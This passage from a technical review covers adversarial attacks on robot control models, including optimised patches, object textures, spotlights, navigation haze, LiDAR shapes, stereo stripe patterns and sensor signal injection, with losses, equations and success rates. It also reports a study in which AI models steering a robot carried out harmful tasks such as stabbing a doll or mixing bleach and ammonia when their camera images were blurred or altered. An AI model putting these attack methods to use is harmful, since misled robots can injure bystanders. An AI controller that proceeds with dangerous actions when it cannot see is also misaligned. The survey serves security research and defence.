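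It seems odd that attacking more steps should weaken the patch. Tae and Lee's explanation is that the steps call for different changes to the same pixels. An attack on several steps follows the sum of their gradients $g_k$, and the gradients of the first and the last step point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.35. Two gradients of equal length at that angle add up to only 57% of what they would if they were aligned. For a set $S$ of attacked steps, the share that survives is

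$$R(S) = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_{k\in S} g_k \right\rVert}{\sum_{k\in S} \lVert g_k\rVert},$$

and it falls from 1 for a single step to 0.45 for all ten.

They tested this with a technique from multi-task learning that removes the part of each gradient that opposes another gradient. With it, attack success rose from 92% to 100% for three steps, from 77% to 100% for five, and from 14.9% to 30.9% for ten. Conflict between gradients clearly matters, but it is probably not the only cause. For three steps, $R$ is still 0.94, a loss that seems too small to explain a drop of 22 points, and the optimiser uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, not its size. The results for three steps also varied between random seeds, by 27.7 points on the Goal suite, so some runs may have ended at poor patches.

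Attacks on any single one of the first six steps broke nearly all tasks, while attacks on the last four had almost no effect. Of the first six, the first step takes the least effort to attack. An early error has time to grow. When the team showed the network the patch at one early step and clean images afterwards, the error first shrank and then grew about threefold.

On π0.5, DRIFT needed a 64-by-64-pixel patch and reached 99.3%. Patches optimised with the loss on the finished action averaged 34.7% on the Spatial suite, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points over three seeds. Those numbers fit one seed that broke every task and two that broke almost none. An attack on the finished action can therefore defeat a flow-matching model, but the optimiser does not reliably find a patch that works.

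In the five π0 rollouts that Tae and Lee traced, the gripper closed after 3.8 control steps on average, compared with about 46 in clean runs. The arm then kept moving with a closed hand, and its closest approach to the object averaged 18.6 cm. The attacker did not choose this specific failure, since the loss only rewards a different velocity.

The patches are also specific to the model they were made for. A 64-pixel patch made for π0 had an attack success rate of 8.9% on π0.5, and one made for π0.5 had a rate of 24.7% on π0. An attacker without access to the target model's gradients needs to exploit something that different models have in common.

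### Features that carry over to other models

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, looked for it in the output of the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into a list of numeric features. Suppose the surrogate's features $f_s$ and the victim's features $f_v$ are related by a matrix $A$ and a remainder $e$:

$$f_v(x) = f_s(x)\,A + e(x).$$

If adding the patch changes the remainder by at most $\varepsilon$, then

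$$\lVert \Delta f_v\rVert_2 \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\lVert \Delta f_s\rVert_2 - \varepsilon ,$$

where $\Delta$ denotes the change that the patch causes and $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ scales any vector. A patch that shifts the surrogate's features far enough must then shift the victim's too. In their measurements, a linear map explained about 65% of the variance in the victim's features. The inequality is weaker than it looks, though. If $A$ flattens even one direction, $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. A shift in features also need not change the action.

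The UPA-RFAS attack maximises how far the patch shifts the model's features, and adds a contrastive term that turns them away from their original direction. Two further terms draw the model's attention to the patch and pull the patch's features towards phrases such as "pick up" or "left" and away from the actual instruction. Before each round of patch updates, an inner loop adds faint noise to the image, at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, to cancel the patch's effect. The patch then has to work despite the noise. The idea comes from image classifiers, where attacks computed on robust models transfer better.

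The team computed the patches on OpenVLA and ran them on three kinds of victim. The table gives success rates with patches from simulated data, averaged over the four suites:

| Victim | No patch | Strongest older loss | UPA-RFAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.00% | 60.75% | 43.50% |
| π0 | 92.00% | 88.50% | 86.00% |

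OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained OpenVLA, so the first two rows show transfer between close relatives. On π0, which has a different architecture and different training data, the patch lowers the policy's performance by six points. With 400 rollouts per figure, the margin of error is about 3.4 points, so the lead over the older loss could be due to chance.

Lu and colleagues also removed parts of the loss one at a time, using patches from real-world data against the models trained per suite. The models' success rate was 61.5% under the full attack and 85.75% without the feature terms. Removing the attention term, the phrases or the inner loop changed the result by 0.75 to 2 points, well within the margin of error, so the experiment provides little evidence that these additions help.

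### Choosing the object by moving the patch

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, take the features from the other end of the model. Their Object-Associated Patch Attack (OAPA) uses FastWAM, a world action model, as the surrogate, and compares its last 32 hidden vectors before they become movements. If $H_c$ and $H_p$ are these vectors without and with the patch, one version of the attack maximises the relative distance

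$$D_R = \frac{\lVert H_p - H_c\rVert}{\lVert H_c\rVert},$$

and another maximises the angle between the two. Neither prescribes a particular wrong movement, so the optimiser can fit one patch to ten tasks that require different movements.

The patch is a square with sides of 25 cm, flat on the table beneath an object that the robot has to handle. During optimisation, a program projects it into both camera views with the right perspective and removes the parts that objects or the arm would hide. An attacker can reuse such a square anywhere, whereas a texture wrapped around an object depends on that object's shape. The team optimised the patch on FastWAM with tasks from the Long suite only, then ran it on all four suites and on four other policies without changing it. Success rates, with 400 rollouts per figure, were:

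| Policy | No patch | Random patch | DRIFT | OAPA, relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 95.50% | 62.25% | 40.75% | 35.25% |
| LaWAM | 99.00% | 92.25% | 56.00% | 41.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50% | 86.00% | 45.00% | 41.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.50% | 55.25% | 49.25% |
| π0 | 93.00% | 76.25% | 34.75% | 24.25% |

A random square of this size already lowers π0's success rate by 17 points on average, and on the Long suite success falls from 85% to 44%. The optimised pattern lowers π0's average by another 52 points, so most of the drop comes from the optimisation. For FastWAM, the random patch lowers success by 33 points and the optimised one by 27 more. On the Spatial suite, FastWAM succeeded slightly more often with the optimised patch (58% of runs) than with the random one (55%).

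The patch's position matters as much as its pattern. When Liu and colleagues put the same patch at three fixed places on the table instead of under the object, π0 succeeded in 50% to 77% of runs. They then used the patch's position to choose which object the robot would fail with. In the six Long suite tasks with two movable objects, they moved the patch from beneath the first object to beneath the second. Across the five policies, 10 of 300 rollouts succeeded. In 253 of the 290 failures, the robot dealt with the first object correctly and then failed, usually while handling the second.

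This is probably because the wrist camera sees the patch up close only when the hand approaches the object above it. Until then, the patch is a small part of the scene and the policy works almost normally. The comparison did not include a random patch, so it does not show how much of this selectivity depends on the optimised pattern. Any large, unfamiliar square might disturb the grasp directly above it more than a grasp elsewhere. The attacker can choose which object to target but cannot control what the arm does instead.

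DRIFT looks much weaker here than in Tae and Lee's own tests. A success rate of 34.75% on π0 corresponds to an attack success rate of 63% by their definition, compared with 99.8% in their tests. The two experiments use the same loss but differ in most other ways. Tae and Lee used π0's own gradients and placed the patch over the gripper, on the same pixels in every frame. Liu and colleagues recomputed the patch on FastWAM and then transferred it to π0. They laid it on the table, where its apparent size and angle change and the arm can cover it.

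The change of model cannot be the only reason for the gap. Even when the DRIFT patch was recomputed on FastWAM itself, with the right gradients, the policy still succeeded in 40.75% of runs. The tabletop position probably accounts for much of the difference, though no experiment has varied it alone. The results for UPA-RFAS changed in the opposite direction. With its patch, π0 still succeeded in 86% of runs in the original paper but only 49% here, where the surrogate was different and a larger patch lay under the target object. Transfer rates from different papers therefore depend as much on the placement of the patch as on the loss.

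### Attackers who see only the start of a run

All these attacks use recordings of whole rollouts. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026; not the UADA team) studies an attacker who sees only the first 10 to 40 frames of a run and must then keep the patch unchanged for the rest of it. The attacker still needs access to the model's attention maps and gradients.

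The method places the patch where the model's attention to the instruction is strongest in the last frame seen. One part of the loss shifts the attention for nouns such as "bowl" away from its normal place. The other part tries to bend the arm's path. It extends the observed path in 100 random directions, fits a smooth curve through each result and picks the direction that gives the sharpest bend. The optimiser then changes the patch until the predicted movements point that way. Failure rates for OpenVLA, as a share of all rollouts, were:

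| Frames seen | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.4% | 83.2% | 47.0% | 71.0% |
| 20 | 70.4% | 86.4% | 60.2% | 73.8% |
| 30 | 73.8% | 90.7% | 72.8% | 86.6% |
| 40 | 72.4% | 89.7% | 71.7% | 89.1% |

The attack gains little beyond 30 frames, perhaps because less of the run is left to disturb. UADA averaged 59% over the four suites with the same 30 frames, while the new attack averaged 81%.

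The comparison omits two relevant controls, a clean run and an unoptimised patch. In the earlier study of OpenVLA, a random patch made 28.8% of Spatial rollouts fail, so the optimisation may have contributed nothing to the 33.4% failure rate after ten frames. The patch also lies in the region the model attends to most, where it can hide the object. On the Long suite, the failure rate was 12.0% for UADA with ten frames, whereas the earlier study measured 46.3% without any patch. The two studies' baselines evidently differ, so their failure rates can't be directly subtracted.

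Time also limits the attack, because computing the patch takes 47 to 53 seconds on an H100 processor and someone then has to put it in place while the robot is still working. The attack is therefore more realistic against a robot that repeats the same task. Printed patches also reduced the success rate of a physical arm.

### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Most optimised patches are squares of coloured noise that a person in the room would notice. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, start from an ordinary picture instead and alter it with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into pictures step by step. Their method, DURA, compresses the picture, adds some noise, and lets the generator remove it again. After every denoising step it nudges the result towards the attacker's goal:

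$$u_{t-1} = \text{Denoise}\!\left((1-\alpha)\,z_t + \alpha\, z_t^{\text{anc}}\right), \qquad z_{t-1} = u_{t-1} - s\,g_t .$$

Here $z_t$ is the compressed picture at step $t$, $s$ is the step size, and $g_t$ is the gradient of a loss that measures the distance to a chosen action, such as standing still. The anchor $z_t^{\text{anc}}$ comes from an undisturbed run of the generator on the same picture. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the anchor keeps the patch from drifting too far from a natural appearance.

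If the attacker can only query the policy, DURA estimates the gradient. It tries $K$ random variations $\epsilon_k$ of the compressed picture, records the loss $L_k$ for each, and averages the variations with the losses as weights:

$$g_t \approx \frac{c_t}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (L_k - b)\,\epsilon_k ,$$

where $c_t$ is a scale factor and $b$ a baseline that reduces the noise in the estimate. The principle resembles that of SPSA, but the variations change the compressed picture and not individual pixels. With 2,048 queries for each of 100 updates, one patch takes about 205,000 queries.

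Han and colleagues used the unaltered picture as a control. On average, OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of rollouts without a patch, 39.5% with the unaltered picture, 86.0% with a patch made from queries alone, and 100% with a patch made using gradients. The query-based patch made less difference on the Long suite, where it caused 80% failures and the unaltered picture already caused 67%. It made more difference against π0-FAST, which failed in 20.8% of rollouts with the unaltered picture and 100% with the query-based patch. A UPA-RFAS patch transferred to π0-FAST caused only 26.0% failures. An attacker who can query a closed model as often as this attack requires can therefore do far better than one who relies on transfer.

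On six computed measures of image quality, images with DURA patches were closer to the patch-free scene than images with UADA, UPA or TMA patches. These measures indirectly test whether a person would overlook a patch. A printed patch also made a physical Franka arm stop while the patch was in view.

### General-purpose models as robot controllers

Some robots use a general-purpose vision-language model instead of a specialised policy. The model receives camera images, chooses a movement, and receives new images after each action. It can also refuse an instruction, so an attacker may try to hide the reason for a refusal. Antipov (2026) reports in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* that researchers tested this in RoboSpoof, a study on Robocurve's website. They let five models control a physical robot with two arms and three cameras: Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Anthropic's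 Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

The robot received five harmful tasks, and the right response to each was to refuse:

- stab an object that turns out to be a baby doll
- lower a socket on an extension lead into water
- pour water into a toaster
- mix bleach with ammonia
- serve a person a drink from a bottle labelled as bleach

The bottles and cups were empty and the socket had no power. The models saw normal images, blurred images, or video that the researchers had altered to make the scene look harmless, with an apple in place of the doll or a drink label on the bleach. The physical objects stayed where they were. The models attempted the harmful task in 81 of 300 trials (27%) with normal images, 263 of 300 (88%) with blurred images, and 291 of 300 (97%) with altered images.

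The blurred condition is more informative than the rewritten video feed because blur needs no optimisation and can come from a dirty lens, whereas an attacker who can rewrite the feed already has a great deal of access. A model that sees an apple and cuts it has also made no error of judgement. When blur prevented the models from identifying the objects, they mostly carried on instead of stopping. They attempted the knife task in 85% of blurred trials, although most had refused when they saw the doll clearly.

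These figures count attempts, not injuries. A separate AI model graded the robot's behaviour, and the researchers did not check where the objects ended up. Antipov does not mention testing harmless tasks under blur. Such tests would show whether the models ever stop because they cannot see well enough.

Gemini 4 Argon attempted 45% of the harmful tasks under blur, while the other four models attempted 97% to 100%. It attempted 85% with altered images. If every model had the same number of trials, the totals imply that the other four attempted all of theirs with altered images.

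## Adversarial objects, textures, light and depth readings

The DRIFT patch sits over the gripper, so it looks the same in every frame. A patch on the table or on a box changes its appearance, because a wrist camera moves towards it and around it. From a distance $r$, and at an angle $\phi$ away from a straight-on view, a flat patch of area $A$ covers an image area of about

$$a = \frac{f^2 A \cos\phi}{r^2},$$

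where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. At 60 degrees the patch has half its full size in the image, and at 80 degrees only 17%. Its pattern also becomes narrower in one direction, so the policy no longer receives the pattern that the optimiser computed.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, measured this loss in simulation. They trained a small neural network to steer a gripper with a wrist camera towards a can of tomato soup. Then they optimised the surface of a mustard bottle to draw the gripper to the bottle instead. For comparison, they optimised the top of a thin slab with the same loss and the same renderer:

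| Viewing angle | Drawn to patch | Drawn to bottle | Missed the can, patch | Missed the can, bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 79.0% |
| 40–50° | 31.0% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 70.0% |
| 60–70° | 15.0% | 40.0% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| 70–90° | 10.6% | 34.2% | 44.2% | 56.6% |

The patch looks smaller when viewed at an angle, but this explains only part of its loss of effectiveness. At 45 degrees it still appears at 71% of its full area, but its ability to attract the gripper has fallen by more than half. The bottle also becomes less effective at an angle, even though it does not look thinner from the side.

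### From the policy's loss to the surface of an object

To optimise a bottle's surface, the attacker has to know how a change of colour at one point affects the policy's loss. A renderer computes each pixel by finding the surface point behind it, looking up the colour there and multiplying it by the light that the point receives. In a simple form, the brightness of pixel $p$ is

$$I_p = s_p \sum_j b_{pj} T_j, \qquad s_p = \rho\left(I_a + I_d \max(0,\, n_p\cdot \ell)\right).$$

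The $T_j$ are the colour values of the texture, and the weights $b_{pj}$ describe how the renderer blends neighbouring values into one pixel. The factor $s_p$ combines the material's reflectance $\rho$, the ambient light $I_a$, and the direct light $I_d$, which is weaker where the surface normal $n_p$ points away from the lamp's direction $\ell$. The chain rule then carries the gradient back from the policy's loss $L$ to the texture:

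$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T_j} = \sum_{\text{frames}} \sum_p \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_p}\, s_p\, b_{pj}.$$

Suppose the ambient light is 0.4, the direct light 0.6 and the reflectance 1, and the surface is tilted 60 degrees away from the lamp. Then $s_p = 0.4 + 0.6\cos 60^\circ = 0.7$. If a pixel blends four texture values equally, raising one of them by 0.1 makes the pixel brighter by $0.7 \times 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.0175$. A renderer that provides these derivatives along with the image is called differentiable.

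Common robot simulators return only the finished image. Lee's team therefore rendered the scene in the ordinary simulator and the bottle a second time in a differentiable renderer, then pasted the second image into the first. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tex3D*, did the same for LIBERO:

$$O_t = m_t \odot x_t^{\text{object}}(T) + (1-m_t)\odot x_t^{\text{scene}}.$$

The mask $m_t$ is 1 where the object is visible and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Since the texture does not affect the object's outline, the mask stays fixed and the gradient is exact as long as the two renderers agree. To make them agree, Chen and colleagues copied the object's position, the camera and the lighting from the simulator at every step. Without an attack, OpenVLA failed at most 1.2 percentage points more often on the combined images than on the originals. Without position alignment,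 the average failure rate under attack fell from 88.1% to 65.8%, and without lighting alignment it fell to 76.8%.

Both studies compute the gradient of the action with respect to the texture within one frame. This gradient omits how the action changes the next image, so the loss has to be a good proxy for what happens over a whole rollout.

### An object that attracts the gripper

An object outside the camera's view cannot disturb the policy. Lee and colleagues therefore chose a loss that brings the gripper closer to the bottle and so keeps the bottle in view:

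$$L_{\text{pose}} = 1 - \cos(v_{\text{hand}}, v_{\text{bottle}}) + 0.1\,\lVert p_{\text{bottle}} - p_{\text{next}}\rVert .$$

The first part is small when the hand heads for the bottle, and the second is small when the commanded next position $p_{\text{next}}$ is near the bottle. Another term shifts the network's sensitivity from the can to the bottle. During optimisation, the team repeatedly ran the policy for ten steps with the current texture, so the texture adapted to the views a misled robot gets, which differ from those on the normal path. The 10,000 iterations took about five hours on one graphics card.

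Across starting distances from 25 to 80 cm, the robot missed the can in an average of 81.8% of episodes and went to the bottle in 80.4%. Without the attack, the policy could succeed from every starting position used. When the loss rewarded only a difference from the normal action, the robot missed the can in 15.2% of episodes and went to the bottle in only a handful. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the bottle leaving the view, after which the policy recovers. The optimiser may also have found a weak texture, since the average movement error was only 0.04, compared with 0.45 for the full method, even though the weaker loss targets that error directly. Either way, the 15.2% result shows that an unusual texture alone does not produce the 81.8% miss rate.

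Distance causes a further conflict, because only broad areas of colour are visible from far away, while fine details matter close up. The team first optimised mainly for distant views, then moved gradually to near ones. Mixing all distances from the start reduced the share of missed cans to 75.4%, and reversing the order reduced it to 69.4% because the later, coarser stage blurred the details.

The texture also worked on policies with other image networks. The robot missed the can in 78.3% of episodes with a larger version of the same network and in about 70% with two different designs. These policies had all learned the same task, so this transfer is easier than transfer between two vision-language-action models. Printed objects also misled a physical robot. However, the task is simple, since the robot only has to reach the can, not grasp it, and the policy is a small network trained only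 for this task.

### Textures on the object the robot handles

Tex3D changes the surface of the object that the robot is supposed to pick up, and its victims are general vision-language-action models. Since a rollout has hundreds of frames, Chen and colleagues gave more weight to the frames in which the scene changes quickly. An image encoder turns each frame into a feature vector $f_t$. The speed of change and the change in that speed are

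$$v_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f_{t+1} - f_{t-1}\rVert, \qquad \alpha_t = |v_t - v_{t-1}| .$$

The method scales both to run from 0 to 1, takes the larger one as the frame's score and converts the scores into weights. In one example the weight was 0.20 at the start of the movement, 0.90 at the grasp and 0.20 again when the robot put the object down. OpenVLA failed 88.1% of the time with these weights, compared with 82.1% with equal weights. The optimiser also sets one colour for each vertex of the object's triangular mesh and blends the colours in between, which makes the pattern smoother than choosing every texture pixel separately.

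The untargeted version pushes the actions away from the normal ones, and the targeted version pulls them towards a movement to a different place. Failure rates, averaged over the four LIBERO suites, were:

| Policy | No attack | Random noise on the texture | One-frame attack | Tex3D, untargeted | Tex3D, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 69.0% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 63.5% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
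| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 52.6% | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 45.4% | 69.3% | 71.2% |

The highest failure rate, 96.7%, comes from the targeted attack on OpenVLA in the Spatial suite, where the policy failed in 15.6% of rollouts without an attack. Painting the object plain red, green, blue or yellow raised OpenVLA's failure rate by at most 8.8 points in any suite, so most of the attack's effect comes from the optimised pattern. Plain colours are a stronger control than faint noise because they change the object's appearance completely. For the targeted attack, the distance between the model's actions and those the attacker chose is a more informative measure than the failure rate. This distance averaged 0.018 for OpenVLA and 0.037 for π0.5, so the texture controlled the movement closely.

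Chen and colleagues found that a flat patch was a stronger attack than a textured object when seen from a fixed angle, causing a 100% failure rate. The failure rate with the patch fell to 67.4% when they varied the camera angle and to 63.4% when they rotated the objects. The textured object caused failure rates between 80.8% and 88.1% under all the changes they simulated.

Textures also transferred better than the patches of Lu, Yu and colleagues. A texture computed on OpenVLA raised π0's failure rate from 4.6% to about 40%, while a patch computed on the same model had raised it by six percentage points. The position of the pattern probably explains much of the difference, since a robot has to look at the object it is about to grasp. This fits the finding that a patch under the target object does more harm than the same patch elsewhere on the table.

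### A spotlight with six settings

A lamp can change how everything on the table looks without anyone touching an object. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) describes FLARE, which searches for the most harmful spotlight. The lamp hangs at a fixed point and shines on the centre of the workspace. The search sets the hue, saturation and brightness value of the lamp's colour, along with its intensity, height and beam width. These six values stay the same throughout a rollout and across all tasks.

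For each setting $\theta$, the program compares the path of the robot's hand under the lamp, $P'_t$, with its path in normal light, $P_t$:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \lVert P_t - P'_t\rVert + 2\,\lVert P_T - P'_T\rVert + 5\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{task failed}].$$

The score is high if the hand strays far on average, ends far from its normal final position and fails the task. The search needs only these outcomes, so the attacker can treat the policy as a black box. Each search has 300 trials, and the first 50 are random. A tree-structured Parzen estimator then divides the past trials into better and worse ones, models where each group lies, and proposes settings that are common among the better trials and rare among the worse. To save time, successive trials alternate between two halves of a suite's ten tasks. Because there are only six numbers to set, the search covers the possible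 settings far more densely than the SPSA attack on a sphere's texture does.

Watanabe and colleagues tested SmolVLA, a compact open model that they trained on LIBERO without any variation in colour. Each success rate comes from 500 rollouts:

| Suite | Normal light | Random spotlight | Optimised spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0.0% |
| Object | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Long | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0.0% |

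Random spotlights cause most of the damage without any search, accounting for 66 of the 81 points lost on the Spatial suite and 82 of the 89 lost on the Object suite. The search adds reliability by finding a single fixed lamp setting under which the robot never succeeded. A policy with a true success rate of 0.6% would fail 500 times in a row only about one time in twenty.

The light mainly disrupts the policy's use of colour. With greyscale images and no spotlight, the same policy succeeded in 0%, 10% and 0% of rollouts on the three suites. The robot's hand also strayed from its normal path, by up to 115.5 cm on the Long suite, and could hit someone standing beside it. OpenVLA was nearly as fragile. An optimised spotlight cut its success rate from 84.0% to 1.6% on Spatial and from 64.8% to 11.2% on Object. Training SmolVLA on randomly recoloured images prevented the failures in simulation,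 but made the policy worse at telling colours apart.

### Haze in front of a navigating agent

Attackers can also place altered objects along a robot's route. *AdvNav* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier attacks on indoor navigation that change the textures or shapes of furniture and other objects, or attach patches to them. Most of these attacks need the model's gradients. AdvNav's own attack works without gradients and adds a smooth, haze-like pattern to every image the agent receives, rather than altering objects. Its closest physical counterpart is fog or a dirty lens.

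The agents follow written instructions through scans of real buildings, choosing at each step which neighbouring viewpoint to move to. The attacker sees the probability the agent gives each possible move and how the run ends. In each round, the program tries adding each of ten patterns to the current haze or subtracting it, and keeps the most harmful result. It then recombines and mutates the best patterns for the next round.

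If the agent has left its route, the program scores the pattern by how far from the goal the agent stopped and how inefficient its path was. As long as the agent stays on the route, these measures barely change, so the program uses the probabilities instead:

$$R = \sum_t \left(z_t^{\text{wrong}} - z_t^{\text{right}}\right).$$

Here $z_t^{\text{right}}$ is the probability of the correct move and $z_t^{\text{wrong}}$ is the probability of the most likely wrong move. If a pattern lowers $z_t^{\text{right}}$ from 0.90 to 0.60 and raises $z_t^{\text{wrong}}$ from 0.05 to 0.35, the agent still moves correctly, but the score for that step rises from −0.85 to −0.25. The score therefore measures the search's progress towards a failure before one occurs. On 165 test instructions, the attack succeeded in 30.9% of cases without this score, 45.7% with this score alone and 47.9% with both.

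Li, Jiang and colleagues report the share of instructions that an agent completes with clear images but fails with altered ones. For HAMT, a model trained for navigation, the share was 49.7% with the haze, 38.7% with a black rectangle in an optimised position and 19.1% with tuned random noise. For MapGPT, which uses a general-purpose model to choose its moves, the share with the haze was 66.0% using Qwen3-VL and 87.3% using GPT-4V. With tuned random noise, it was 58.8% and 76.9% respectively.

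Some of the failures reported for MapGPT may be due to chance rather than haze. The program computes a separate haze for each instruction and may run the agent up to 200 times to find it. An agent that fails by chance in 1% of its runs has an 87% probability of failing at least once in 200 runs. The percentages reported for GPT-4V under the four attacks cannot all refer to the same number of instructions, so its results with clear images probably varied between runs. Repeating the clear-image runs equally often would show how many of the failures the haze caused.

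### Shapes that a laser scanner misses

Cameras infer distance, but a LiDAR scanner measures it by timing the return of laser pulses. Printed colours have little effect on that measurement, so the attacker has to change an object's shape. Suppose a pulse leaves the scanner at $o$ in direction $d$ and hits a flat triangle of the object's surface with normal $n$ and a corner at $v$. The measured distance is

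$$r = \frac{n\cdot(v-o)}{n\cdot d}.$$

If the optimiser moves a corner slightly, $r$ changes smoothly, so the gradient can pass from the detector's confidence through the measured points to the corners. This works only while the pulse hits the same triangle. At the object's edge, a tiny movement can make the pulse miss the object and hit something metres behind it, and the gradient does not reflect that jump. Many detectors also sort the points into boxes and count them. Counts have no useful gradient either, so the attacker replaces them with a smooth approximation.

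A detector has few points to work with. A scanner with 0.2 degrees between columns and 0.4 degrees between rows records about 25 points from an object 50 cm wide and high that is 20 m away, and a modest change in the object's shape can move all of them.

In 2019, Yulong Cao and colleagues used this approach to design and 3D-print objects that the LiDAR detector in Apollo, Baidu's driving software, failed to detect. In 2020, James Tu and colleagues optimised a single shape that hid a car when placed on its roof, with a success rate of 80%. They added a term to the loss to keep the shape smooth, since a surface full of tiny spikes would be hard to make.

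### Stripes that shift an obstacle

A stereo camera estimates distance from two images taken side by side. The program finds the same point in both and measures how far it has shifted, a number called the disparity $d$. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, derives the distance from similar triangles:

$$z = \frac{fB}{d},$$

where $B$ is the spacing between the two cameras. The difficulty lies in finding the same point. As Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, write it, a pattern that repeats every $s$ pixels gives the matching cost $C$ of a pixel $x$ the same repetition:

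$$C(x,d) \approx C(x, d + ns) \quad \text{for every whole number } n .$$

A stereo camera with focal length $f = 700$ pixels and baseline $B = 12$ cm has $fB = 84$ pixel-metres, so a wall 10 m away has a disparity of 8.4 pixels. If the wall has stripes that repeat every 4.4 pixels, or about 6 cm, a disparity of 4.0 pixels matches equally well and gives a distance of 21 m. A simple program that first compares whole-pixel shifts places the wall at 21 m, because a shift of 4 lines up exactly with the neighbouring stripe, while a shift of 8 is 0.4 pixels away from the true disparity.

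In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and to their calibration. They used simple repeating patterns to control how far away real obstacles appeared. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the patterns could make an obstacle appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. The researchers found the weakness in two classical matching programs and in neural networks, and also tested a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR. In a driving test, showing the pattern for half a second was enough to trigger emergency braking.

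A repeated texture alone does not always fool a stereo network. In *DepthVanish*, Xing and colleagues put a small patch of repeated texture 7 m from the camera, and the neural network RAFT-Stereo estimated 7.1 m. Vertical gaps between the repeated elements raised the estimate to 12.7 m, and a grid of gaps raised it to 14.1 m. A network can use the surroundings of a small patch to choose among the possible matches, so the layout and size of the pattern matter. The team then used gradients to optimise the layout and texture together, and a patch computed on one network also disrupted the depth estimates of four others. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) instead describes a search among about 44,000 combinations of simple elements such as stripes and checkerboards. Its patches transferred to other models better than patches with individually optimised pixels.

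The difference between a stripe and an optimised texture matters when investigating a collision. An optimised texture exploits what a particular network has learned, so the engineer can compare networks or examine the training data. Stripes remove information from the images. Both matches are consistent with what the cameras recorded, so a new network given the same two images faces the same ambiguity. The error does not by itself indicate an attacker. Sara Rampazzi, who led the stripe research, says in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) that such errors can also arise naturally, for example in front of a striped fence.

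The engineer can also use the equation to check whether the stripes caused the error, by converting the wrong and the true distance back into disparities and taking the difference. For the wall, this is 8.4 − 4.0 = 4.4 pixels, exactly one stripe period. If the difference is not close to a multiple of the period, the error probably has another cause. A second pair of cameras with a different spacing can reveal the error while the robot is running. With a spacing of 18 cm, the false matches beyond the wall would lie at about 15 and 33 m instead of 21 m, and only the true distance of 10 m would fit both pairs.

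### Interference with the sensor itself

An attacker can also send a signal straight into a sensor. Unlike a patch, the signal can be switched on for a moment and leaves nothing behind. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reproduced six such attacks on cameras and two on microphones. Lasers can blind a camera or draw coloured stripes across its image, a projector can add false shapes, and electromagnetic pulses can discolour or cut up the image during transmission. Ultrasound can shake an image stabiliser's motion sensor, which makes the stabiliser blur a sharp picture. Inaudible ultrasound can also drown out a spoken instruction at the microphone or add a new one, such as an order not to move. For several attacks, the team recorded the disturbance on real hardware and added it to LIBERO's images or to the spoken instruction at three strengths. They tested four vision-language-action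 models and confirmed on a physical arm that the attacks can make such models misbehave.

Touch sensors have a similar weakness. Many contain a small magnet in soft rubber, and chips beneath it measure how the magnetic field changes when something presses on the rubber. To cancel outside fields, the sensor subtracts the readings of neighbouring chips. This works for a loudspeaker 10 cm away, because its field differs by only about 6% between chips 100 and 102 mm from it. But the field of a magnet 1 mm from one chip and 3 mm from the next differs 27-fold, so subtraction leaves most of it. In *PhantomTac*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid magnets half a millimetre thick under a product label. One magnet 3 mm across added a false force of about 4.2 newtons, while their gripper was set to stop closing at 1.3 to 2 newtons. The gripper stopped too early and dropped the box when the false force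 added to the real one, and crushed the box when the false force cancelled part of the real one. The dropping attack worked in more than 95% of grasps as long as the gripper touched the label within 8 mm of the intended spot. The attack involved no neural network. Zhang and colleagues propose comparing the touch reading with the gripper's motor current, which rises when the fingers meet real resistance.

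## Following gradients through a simulator

Texture attacks such as Lee and colleagues' compute gradients only within single frames. To optimise an object's starting position or another car's route, a tester has to trace the effects of each change over time.

### Two paths through each step

Let $x_t$ be the state of the robot and its surroundings at step $t$, and $\theta$ the environment parameters. A renderer $R$ turns the state into an observation, the policy $\pi$ picks an action, and a motion model $f$ computes the next state:

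$$o_t = R(x_t,\theta), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, \theta).$$

Write $s_t = dx_t/d\theta$ for the sensitivity of the state to the parameters. The chain rule gives

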